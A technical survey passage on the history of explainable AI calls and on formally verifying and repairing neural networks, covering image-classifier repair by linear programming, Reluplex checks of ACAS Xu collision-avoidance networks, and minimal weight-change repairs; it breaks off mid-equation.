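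DARPA set aside part of the programme for the psychology of explanation. That part produced *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review of what makes an explanation good.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) held its first workshop on explainable AI in 2017. The organisers asked for related work and posted a reading list of 23 articles. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, found that almost all the articles on the list described ways to generate explanations automatically. They objected that researchers were mostly building explanations for people like themselves. Of the 17 articles they judged to be on topic, only four tested their methods with data from studies of human behaviour.

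Miller and colleagues also summarised psychologists' findings about explanation. People judge an explanation largely by whether it is useful and relevant, more than by how likely the stated cause is to be true, and they tend to prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. They can therefore be satisfied with a wrong explanation, which complicates the hope that explanations will make AI safe.

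The call for the following year's workshop, in Magazzeni (2018), *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, has the same emphasis. It gives the example of a delivery drone that explains to its remote operator when it will depart from its normal behaviour, for instance to avoid leaving a fragile package in an unsafe place. The organisers asked how to design explainable models and how to measure the quality of explanations.

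In the European Union, it was unclear whether people already had a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and recitals are not binding by themselves.

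Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists, and that the binding articles require at most general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles objected the same year that information is "meaningful" only if people can use it to exercise their rights, for example to contest a decision, which often requires an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

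The ruling also shows how far this debate was from formal proof, because a verifier needs the formula that the court considered insufficient and cannot use a plain-language summary.

### Calls for proofs, evidence and smaller models

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, proposed a research agenda for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically stated requirements. Because nobody can define a cat or a car in terms of pixels, the paper proposed stating the requirement for the whole system. For example, a car with an emergency brake should keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and engineers can express that precisely without defining what an obstacle looks like. Much of the agenda concerns how to model the system's surroundings, write the specification and make verification fast enough. It also calls for designing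 systems to be correct from the start, which has the same aim as repair but does not begin with a faulty trained network.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The seven requirements in the guidelines include transparency, which covers explainability, and technical robustness, which covers resistance to attack. The guidelines rely mainly on testing for evidence, including tests by "red teams" that deliberately try to make a system fail, and do not require a mathematical proof of the system's behaviour.

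A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a group from 30 institutions, focused on AI developers in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many companies had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues noted that aeroplane passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical standards, and would not trust a manufacturer on its advertising alone. They wanted developers to make claims that evidence can support or refute. For example, a user might want to check how private a translation service is, and a regulator might need to trace what led to an accident with a self-driving car.

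The 2020 report "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations, including outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety problems, records of how a system was developed, and public funding for academic computing so that universities can check industry's claims. A footnote explains that the report uses "verifiable" in a looser sense than formal verification does. Formal verification seeks certainty under stated assumptions, while most of the claims the report covers can only be shown to be likely or unlikely to be true.

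Berghoff and colleagues approached the subject from computer security. They doubted that any single measure would protect a neural network and recommended combining several, from background checks on developers to cryptographic protection of training data. In their view, verification had produced few practically usable results, and it was unclear whether anyone would ever be able to formally certify an arbitrary AI system. They therefore argued that systems for safety-critical uses should be as small as the required performance allows and, where possible, divided into small modules that engineers can explain and verify separately. They also noted that any guarantee applies only to one version of a network, so a network that keeps learning would need repeated checks.

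### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Together these documents call for explanations a person can follow, proofs about a network's behaviour, and claims by developers that outsiders can check. People use "verifiable" loosely for all three, but a network can meet one of these demands without meeting another.

The network f is simple enough to explain completely. Its output rises by 2 for each unit of x up to x = 1, and by 1 for each unit after that. This explanation is true and easy to follow, but f still breaks the requirement that f(x) ≤ 3.5 for x from 0 to 3. The explanation makes the fault easy to see but does not make the network safe.

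Suppose a company repairs f by changing the output weight from −1 to −1.25, proves that the new network meets the requirement, and keeps the weights secret. The proof is valid, but outsiders have to trust the company that it is. However many inputs they test, each correct output shows only that the network is right for that input. To check the claim for the whole range, they need the weights or an auditor they trust who has seen them.

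Researchers can also prove that a network has a property without being able to explain its predictions. Pulina and Tacchella proved that their best robot-arm network never predicts a position beyond ±0.355 metres, but their proof does not explain why the network predicts 0.2 metres for one set of joint angles and 0.3 for another.

For larger networks, explanations and proofs tend to reveal different faults. Berghoff and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises "yield" signs by a text tag, "@yieldphoto", which happens to appear on the training photographs. A heat map of the pixels behind each decision can expose this, but a proof that small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged would not, because the classifier may still recognise the tag after such changes. Berghoff and colleagues also cite research showing that an attacker can alter an image so that the heat map changes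 completely while the network's answer stays the same. An explanation that looks reasonable is therefore no evidence that the network will behave well on other inputs.

The word "verification" was still ambiguous in 2025. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) study AI systems that divide up capacity in mobile phone networks. They argue that explanations alone cannot guarantee reliable operation and that verification has to complement them. But their "verifier" is a decision tree that predicts a user's service type from traffic data and warns operators when the prediction does not fit. It was correct for 82% of the samples from one system and 91% from another. The tree runs much faster than an SMT solver and may be useful as an alarm, but it does not prove any property of the systems it monitors.

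### Did these calls lead to interest in repair?

Guidotti and Leofante, who thought they did, mention only two calls, the DARPA programme and the IJCAI workshop. Both were mostly about explanation. The table compares them with the other calls of the period.

| Call | Main request | Asks for formal proof? | Asks for correction of trained models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2016 | Explanations for users | No | As an ideal, mostly out of reach |
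| IJCAI workshops, 2017 and 2018 | Explanations for users | No | No |
| GDPR, 2016 | Information about automated decisions | No | No, only of personal data |
| Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | Systems that provably meet requirements | Yes | Mainly correct design from the start |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI | No | Only in general terms |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Claims that outsiders can check | Not in the ten recommendations | No |
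| Berghoff and colleagues, 2020 | Combined defences and smaller models | As a subject for research | No, though modules can be replaced |

The dates also count against a simple version of the claim. Pulina and Tacchella repaired a network in 2010, six years before the DARPA call, because industrial users needed guarantees. In the 2018 survey, Leofante and his co-authors gave a different reason for the new interest in verification, the discovery of adversarial examples. Even in the 2019 paper, Guidotti and Leofante rely on that reason when they discuss repair. They argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks no matter how accurate they are, and present repair as one way to make them respond correctly.

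A weaker version of this claim is more plausible, since public calls can bring money and attention to a field without determining which problems it works on. Researchers who work on proofs also have good reason to cite a prominent programme on a related subject. There were better calls to cite, however. Seshia and colleagues had asked for proofs in 2016, and in 2017 DARPA opened a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, for safety evidence about vehicles and other machines that learn. Guidotti and Leofante offer no evidence, such as funding records or publication counts, of how much any of these calls mattered.

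The strongest link between repair and the DARPA programme is the aim of letting users correct mistakes. But the users DARPA had in mind were analysts or test operators with no training in machine learning. Formal repair requires someone who can write a mathematical specification, choose which weights to change and run a solver, so it serves the engineers who build the system.

The request for smaller models fits repair best, because a solver can handle fewer parameters more easily. Berghoff and colleagues made this request to aid explanation and verification. Guidotti and Leofante had already tried something similar for repair in 2019, replacing the last layers of an image classifier with a much simpler component before changing any weights.

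## 2019: repairing an image classifier by simplifying it first

Pulina and Tacchella, who had repaired the robot-arm network in 2010, worked with Guidotti and Leofante in 2019 on repairing image classifiers. Their paper, *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (2019), treats adversarial examples as the fault to repair and the size of the networks as the main obstacle to formal repair. The robot-arm network had 25 parameters, while a typical image classifier of the time had, according to the paper, more than a hundred million.

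Their first plan was to have a solver change a network's parameters directly, under constraints that guaranteed correct answers on a set of adversarial examples. Guidotti (2021), in a doctoral summary also called *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, recalls that even their test networks had too many parameters for this. So they replaced the largest part of each network with something simpler and repaired the replacement.

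### A method from prosthetic hands

The method came from earlier work on prosthetic hands. Sensors on the forearm pick up electrical signals from the muscles, and a learned controller turns them into motor commands. In *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (2019), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues describe a dangerous fault in such controllers. The controller is trained only on muscle signals up to the level the user reached during recording. When the user tenses the muscles further to hold an object more firmly, the predicted grip can weaken. In one example it falls to zero at about twice the recorded level, so the hand would drop the object.

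They first repaired the controller much as Pulina and Tacchella had repaired theirs, by retraining it with new examples near the faults that an SMT solver found. Eighteen able-bodied people then steered a virtual hand in a test designed to provoke the fault. The participants succeeded in 14.58% of tasks with the original controller and in about 46% with a repaired one. A simpler method, which checked for faults only at evenly spaced signal levels, also made the controller more reliable, though the team noted that it gives no formal guarantee.

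In *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization* (2019), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues replaced the retraining with a linear program. Their controller computes a fixed list of features from the muscle signals, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The output is a curved function of the signals but a linear function of the weights, so "full grip at this signal level" is a linear constraint on the weights. The repair is a loop:

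1. Check evenly spaced signal levels for each action, such as making a fist, and find the one with the worst fault.
2. Add these points to a list.
3. Solve for new weights that give full activation at every point on the list, while keeping the weight changes and the errors on a sample of the training data small.
4. Repeat until the check finds no fault.

The loop took less than three minutes on average. With 300 features, the mean squared error on the training data rose from 0.0005 to 0.0012, which is tolerable. With only ten features, it rose from 0.014 to 0.437, which makes the controller useless. The team's description of the result as "mathematically guaranteed to be safe" is too strong, because the check covers only evenly spaced points, and the team had said that this kind of check gives no formal guarantee. The linear program does guarantee full activation at the points on its list.

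### Replacing the last layers

The image classifiers in the 2019 experiments have two parts. The first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. It consists of convolutional layers, in which each node takes its input from a small patch of the image and nodes that detect the same pattern in different places share their weights. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The second part turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. It consists of fully connected layers, in which every node receives every output of the previous layer.

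Guidotti and Leofante trained one such network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced the fully connected layers with a linear support vector machine trained on the features. This classifier computes one weighted sum of the features per class, and its training places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Reusing trained layers is a form of transfer learning, which they used to leave a solver with fewer unknowns rather than for the usual purpose of saving data and computation.

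| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Features per image | 800 | 4,096 |
| Parameters in the original last layers | 405,510 | About 4.7 million |
| Weights in the linear replacement | About 8,000 | 40,960 |
| Test accuracy of the original network | 97.12% | 85.4% |
| Test accuracy after the replacement | 98.72% | 85.6% |

The replacement did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR10 difference is about 20 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be due to chance. The MNIST gain is too large to be due to chance, but the original network was weak. It misclassified 2.88% of digits, while the much simpler network that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013 misclassified 1.54%. Better training alone might have closed the gap.

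Guidotti and Leofante call the new networks hybrids. The hybrids were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples than the originals, but the two researchers did not see this as a limitation, since they meant to repair the hybrids anyway.

Freezing the convolutional layers matters as much as the smaller number of weights. It turns the features of a given image into fixed numbers, so every score is linear in the remaining weights, as it was for the two-ReLU network f when only its output weights could change. (Guidotti and Leofante also built hybrids with a curved boundary between classes. These were about as accurate, but repairing them would have required a non-linear solver.)

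For CIFAR10, even 40,960 variables were too many for Guidotti and Leofante's solver, so they compared each feature's values on ordinary and adversarial images using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test estimates how often a shift at least as large would occur by chance if the attack had no systematic effect on the feature. They kept only the features for which this probability was below 0.1 and let the solver change only the weights on those. This left fewer than 6,000 variables, or fewer than 600 features.

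The threshold is loose enough that about 400 of the 4,096 features would pass it by chance even if the attack affected none of them, so many of the retained features may have little to do with the attack.

### The repair as a linear program

The repair starts from one adversarial example with features xⱼ. The classifier has a weight wᵢⱼ for each class i and feature j, and yᵢ is the correct score for class i. Guidotti and Leofante don't explain how they set the correct scores, but the scores of the unaltered image would be a natural choice. The unknowns are the weight changes γᵢⱼ and a slack δᵢ for each class, which is the error that remains in that score:

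minimise Σ |γᵢⱼ| + Σ δᵢ

subject to yᵢ − δᵢ ≤ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ) xⱼ ≤ yᵢ + δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0, for every class i

The program brings each score to within δᵢ of its correct value and minimizes the total weight change plus the total slack. The prosthesis repair had no slack at the unsafe points, where full activation was a strict requirement.

A case with two features and two classes shows what the slack does. Suppose the cat score is x₁ − x₂ and the dog score is x₂ − x₁. A picture of a cat has features (0.8, 0.4), so it scores 0.4 for cat and −0.4 for dog. An attack changes the features to (0.4, 0.8), which swaps the scores and changes the label to "dog". If the original scores are correct, each score is now wrong by 0.8.

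Changing the weight on the larger feature corrects a score with the smallest adjustment, because a change there has the most effect. Each score needs a weight change of 0.8/0.8 = 1, so correcting both gives an objective value of 2. Correcting half of each error gives 1.8, and leaving the weights alone and accepting the errors as slack gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The program minimizes this value, so it changes nothing, and the network still classifies the cat as a dog.

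The same holds for any single example whose features are all below 1 in size. Let M be the size of the largest feature. Changing the weights of one class by a total of g moves its score by at most M·g, so it removes at most M·g of slack. If M is below 1, every weight change is larger than the slack it removes, so the optimal solution leaves all the weights as they are. The solver correctly reports that it has found the optimum, but the network still misclassifies the example.

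If M is above 1, the program instead corrects every score exactly. The outcome can therefore depend on the units of the features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the scores for every picture unchanged, but it raises the larger feature of the altered cat to 1.6, so a weight change of 0.5 per class is enough.

| Features | Option | Weight change | Slack | Total cost | Label |
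|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Change nothing | 0 | 1.6 | **1.6** | Dog |
| Original units | Correct both scores | 2 | 0 | 2 | Cat |
| Doubled | Change nothing | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Dog |
| Doubled | Correct both scores | 1 | 0 | **1** | Cat |

Because of the slack, solving the program does not guarantee the right label even for the example under repair, though the user can check it by running the network afterwards. The MNIST repair used a single example and did change the classifier, so if Guidotti and Leofante solved the program as printed, at least one feature of that example must have been 1 or larger. With several examples, one weight change can reduce the slack on many of them at once, which makes a change more likely to be worthwhile. But the program may also let one example get worse if the total falls.

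Guidotti and Leofante say the slack was necessary to keep the problem solvable, but a single example doesn't need it, at least in exact arithmetic, because changing the weight of any nonzero feature can move a score to any value. With 800 features, exact solutions exist for up to 800 examples, provided no example's feature list is a weighted sum of the others.

A larger penalty on slack would also have worked. In the original units of the cat example, any penalty above 1.25 per unit gives the full correction the lower objective value. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a repair method for text classifiers, also freezes the earlier layers and allows slack, but with an adjustable penalty. It solves a series of such programs and counts the repair as converged only when every repaired input has the right label by a set margin.

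The 2019 program also lacks the term that protected the training data in the prosthesis repair. Only the preference for small weight changes protects other images, and in the cat example that isn't enough. With doubled features, the repaired classifier has a cat score of 0.5x₁ and a dog score of −0.5x₁. ReLU outputs are never negative, so it labels every picture with x₁ above zero "cat", including pictures of dogs. With 800 features the damage would normally be much smaller, but the program doesn't limit it.

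### Results on digits and photographs

Guidotti and Leofante generated adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method at six strengths, up to an ε of 0.15 per pixel for MNIST and 0.025 for CIFAR10. On MNIST, a repair based on a single adversarial example let the hybrid classify at least 20% of the adversarial examples correctly. That is a good result for one example, though as many as 80% may still be misclassified.

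The improvement on CIFAR10 was small, which Guidotti and Leofante attribute to the greater complexity of both the network and the images. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) later found a similar difference in *NNrepair*, where they used a solver to change a few weights in the last layer of their own networks. Accuracy on adversarial digits rose from 28.37% to 38.77%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 3.14 points. On adversarial CIFAR10 photographs, accuracy rose by only 0.27 points. They evaluated their repairs on test images and offered no formal guarantee.

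Guidotti and Leofante then ran new attacks on the repaired hybrids, and these still worked. The repaired and unrepaired hybrids each had some resistance to examples made for the other. They suggest that the two sets of examples belong to different categories. A simpler explanation is that the attack follows the slopes of the network it targets, and the repair had changed those slopes.

The original networks were more robust to this attack than the repaired hybrids, because replacing the fully connected layers reduced robustness more than the repair increased it.

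Guidotti and Leofante conclude that the replacement barely affects accuracy and makes repair feasible with a fairly simple program. They call the generalisation on MNIST acceptable but concede that on CIFAR10 it is "still not completely achieved". They also suggest that weakness against new attacks may matter less with real adversaries than with artificial ones, which seems optimistic given how often attackers have adapted to published defences. In 2021 Guidotti described the hybrids as robust to the adversarial examples generated before the repair but not to the attack in general. The claim about the earlier examples is more favourable than the 2019 results, in which the repair was certain to fix only a fifth of them on MNIST and helped little on CIFAR10.

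The 2019 paper ends with a plan to repair convolutional networks without replacing their last layers. Leofante's next repair method also dropped the linear program. In *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) correct a finite list of misclassified inputs by making gradient-based changes to selected weights. They report that their method loses up to 90% less accuracy than other repair methods.

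### Pruning, and what a proof about a simpler network covers

The Genoa group also tried to simplify networks by pruning, which removes or merges parts of a trained network, usually to fit it onto small devices. Guidotti reports in *Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that pruned networks were easier to verify with every pruning and verification method tried, while their accuracy and robustness stayed comparable. Removing whole nodes seemed to help more than removing single weights. When a node is removed, the solver no longer has to consider the two cases of its ReLU, whereas removing a weight only shortens the formula inside the ReLU.

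However, a proof about a simplified network does not carry over to the original. Removing the second node of f leaves the function 2x, which has no bend between 0 and 3 and takes a single calculation to check. But 2x reaches 6 at x = 3, which breaks the requirement f(x) ≤ 5 that f meets. Guidotti acknowledged in 2021 that the group had not established a formal connection between pruned and original networks, and had assumed that users would deploy the pruned ones. The hybrids depend on the same assumption, which is harder to accept in their case because the original networks withstood attacks better.

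## 2017 to 2021: from exact checking to repairs with a proof

The linear program that Guidotti and Leofante used in 2019 worked on individual images and guaranteed nothing about the inputs between them. Repairs that cover every input in a region grew out of Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues built in 2017 to check networks. In 2020 Goldberger and colleagues used this kind of checking to search for better weights, and in 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to repair whole regions with a linear program. The Reluplex group and these two later groups tested their methods on the same aircraft software, and the two later groups tried to fix the same fault in it.

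### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. They then replaced the table with 45 trained neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

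Each network's five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system advises the option with the lowest score. Albarghouthi's example of a collision-avoidance requirement, that the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500, comes from this system.

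Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for a neural network, because a network's inputs are continuous and a fault can lie between the simulated cases. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and earlier dedicated verification tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

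### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it gives zero). Trying every combination for 300 ReLUs would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ linear programs, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex puts off these choices and often never has to make them. It treats the input and the output of each ReLU as two separate variables, which may disagree for a while, and then works as follows:

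1. Use the simplex method to bring every variable within its allowed range.
2. If the output of some ReLU does not match its input, change one of the two so that they match, and return to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem in two. Assume in one half that the ReLU is active and in the other that it is inactive.
4. Stop when everything fits, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the requirement.

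The two-ReLU function f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 3, shows why corrections alone may not be enough. Suppose the solver searches for an x with f(x) ≥ 3.6, which would break the requirement f(x) ≤ 3.5. It might start by setting the output of the first ReLU to 3.6, which requires x = 1.8. But the second ReLU must then output 0.8, which lowers f(x) to 2.8. Raising the first output to 4.4 compensates for this but moves x to 2.2, where the second ReLU outputs 1.2 and f(x) is again too low. The next values of x are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.55, which approach 2.6 but never reach it. If the solver now splits and assumes that the second ReLU is active, f(x) becomes x + 1, and the simplex method finds x = 2.6 at once.

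Even this split is avoidable. The second ReLU never outputs less than zero, so f(x) ≥ 3.6 requires the first one to output at least 3.6. Then x is at least 1.8 and x − 1 is at least 0.8, so the second ReLU must be active. Reluplex derives bounds like these throughout the search. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was active.

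Reluplex and five existing solvers had up to four hours to answer each of eight simple questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Of the four general SMT solvers, two answered two questions each and two answered none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, answered three within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases.

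### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but an algorithm that could quickly find one in any network that has one would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" is 1 − c. A single ReLU then computes whether the condition holds:

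1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one part is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU gives zero and the result is 1. If no part is true, the result is 0. The network adds these results for all the conditions. With 20 conditions, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output 20, so a fast verifier would solve any such puzzle quickly.

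The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and 0.5 is neither true nor false. The original proof added a small component to each input to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that this component excluded nothing. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues corrected the error in a later version too, in a slightly different way.)

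Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof. The original had not shown that counterexamples have few enough digits to be checked quickly. They proposed recording which ReLUs are active instead of the input itself, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, and for any fixed number of them the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network. But making networks shallow does not remove the difficulty, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

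### What Reluplex proved and refuted

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were often easier. Katz and colleagues formulated ten requirements. Each time in the table is the total for all the networks on which the solver reached an answer.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
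| 2. "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in the same situation | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Strong right if it is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 |
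| 6. "Clear of conflict" if it is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or weak left, if vertical separation is large and the previous advice was weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Strong left if the other aircraft is nearby, even after weak right | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a distant aircraft | 1 | Proved | 6 |

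Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. This was a large advance on the 2010 work on a robot arm, whose neural network had three hidden nodes.

The 35 counterexamples to requirement 2 did not lead to any repairs. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The requirement was therefore wrong, and a provable repair of all 35 counterexamples would have removed acceptable behaviour from the networks.

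Requirement 8 was different because the counterexample revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the plan in 2017 was to fix it by retraining. This network, labeled N₂,₉, became the standard test for formal repair.

Checking also takes longer as the region grows. Katz and colleagues proved that a network's advice for one input stays the same when each input value changes by up to 0.01. That proof took six seconds, while a proof for changes of up to 0.1 around the same input took four hours.

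The ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 checks based on the same ten requirements, and the organisers allowed each tool 116 seconds per check. Many of the checks now take far less. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that six tools took between 1.7 and 19 seconds on one of them, though they ran on newer hardware than Reluplex did.

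Rounding errors remain a problem. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. In the 2026 competition, some counterexamples broke a requirement only if the judges allowed an error of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues explain that such a counterexample still earned points but no longer counted against another tool's proof. Rounding also matters for repair, because the smallest repair usually moves an output exactly to the limit the requirement allows.

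### Searching for the smallest change with a verifier

A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input. Goldberger and colleagues, including Katz, instead kept the faulty input fixed and searched for weights.

Their toy network has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two scores, and its label is the one with the higher score. For the input (3, 4), the hidden nodes compute ReLU(3 − 8) = 0 and ReLU(6 − 4) = 2, and the scores are −2 for label 1 and 2 for label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct. If the four weights of the first layer may change by w₁ to w₄, the hidden nodes compute

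ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

This is again a small ReLU network, but its inputs are now the weight changes. A verifier can therefore check whether any changes of at most δ give label 1 a score at least as high as label 2's. Repeating the check with different values of δ narrows down the smallest sufficient change. In the toy network, the answer is yes for δ = 1 and 0.5, no for 0.25 and yes for 0.375. The search converges on 2/7, or about 0.29.

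If only the last layer may change, no ReLU comes after the unknown weights, so a linear program is enough. Guidotti and Leofante had obtained the same simplification by freezing the convolutional layers. For the toy network, the smallest repair of the last layer changes two weights by 1 each, which makes both scores exactly 0. Goldberger and colleagues settle ties arbitrarily, so the repaired network could still output the wrong label. To prevent this, a user would have to require a small margin between the scores.

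With several faulty inputs, the verifier needs a copy of the network for each one, and the difficulty can grow exponentially with the total size of the copies. Goldberger and colleagues therefore limited their experiments to the last layer. Refaeli and Katz later extended the approach to several layers.

The first experiment was about removing watermarks, which are secret images that a vendor trains a network to mislabel in a chosen way so that the vendor can recognise stolen copies. Removing a watermark means changing the label the network gives a particular image, so mathematically it is a repair. The network classified handwritten digits and had 150 hidden nodes and 100 watermarks. Goldberger and colleagues measured the size of a change by either the largest change to any weight or the sum of the changes to all weights. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary digits after the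 smallest change by each measure.

| Watermarks removed | Smallest largest change | Smallest total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | Not attempted |

Each of these changes is the smallest possible by its measure, up to a small tolerance. Yet when the measure was the largest change to any single weight, changing the label of one image reduced accuracy by ten points on average. The average loss was smaller when the measure was the total change, but in the worst case removing one watermark reduced accuracy to 56%. One example shows why accuracy fell. The first measure allowed changes to almost all of the 1,500 weights in the last layer, by up to 0.32 each, while the second put the whole change into a single weight, which moved by about 35. Watermarks are probably harder to change than ordinary mistakes, since the vendor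 deliberately trained the network to mislabel them. Still, the results are strong evidence that a provably minimal change in weights can greatly reduce accuracy.

Goldberger and colleagues did not attempt the total-change measure for more than five watermarks because it took too long. They thought the absolute values in this measure ruled out a linear program, but a linear program can minimise a sum of absolute values with extra variables. Sotoudeh and Thakur later used this method.

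The second experiment was the attempt to repair N₂,₉ so that it would meet requirement 8 on the whole region. It used a loop:

1. Start with the counterexample that Reluplex had found.
2. Find the smallest change to the last layer that corrects every counterexample on the list.
3. Check the changed network. If it meets the requirement, stop.
4. Otherwise add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

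The first two rounds each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by tiny amounts of no more than about 0.003. After several days the verifier was still checking the third version, and Goldberger and colleagues stopped it. They had corrected three inputs but had no proof for the region. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the fault was not confined to one part of the region.

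*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* argues that repairs restricted to the last layer come too late in the network to correct realistic faults. Its method divides the region into small pieces, repairs a separate copy of the network for each faulty piece by fixing the outputs of a few nodes, and verifies each copy on its piece. A gate then selects the right copy for each input. The method succeeded in 98.46% of the ACAS Xu tasks and took 6.5 minutes on average. However, the user has to run a collection of networks behind the gate, and the method does not limit how much each copy may change.

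### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur started from the problem they call coupling, in which an inner weight affects both the slopes and the borders of the linear regions. Their example network can be written, for inputs from 0 to 2, as

g(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

(It has a third hidden node that matters only for negative inputs.) The output is −x up to x = 1 and −1 after that. Changing the weight inside the second ReLU from 1 to 2 gives the right-hand region a slope of 1 and moves its border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. An input such as 0.7 is then in that region, so its output is not a linear function of the weight.

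Their solution, the decoupled network, has two copies of the weights. The first, the activation channel, always keeps the original weights and only determines which ReLUs are active. The second, the value channel, computes the output. A node in the value channel passes its input through, even when that input is negative, if the corresponding node in the activation channel is active, and gives zero otherwise. As long as both copies have the same weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

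A repair changes only the value channel, so the borders don't move. Let a be the change to the weight in the first ReLU of g, b the change to the weight in the second, and c the change to the second's constant. The output is −(1 + a)x for x up to 1, and −(1 + a)x + (1 + b)x − 1 + c for larger x. For any fixed x, both expressions are linear in a, b and c.

The original outputs are −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the first has to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. The constraints are

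−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

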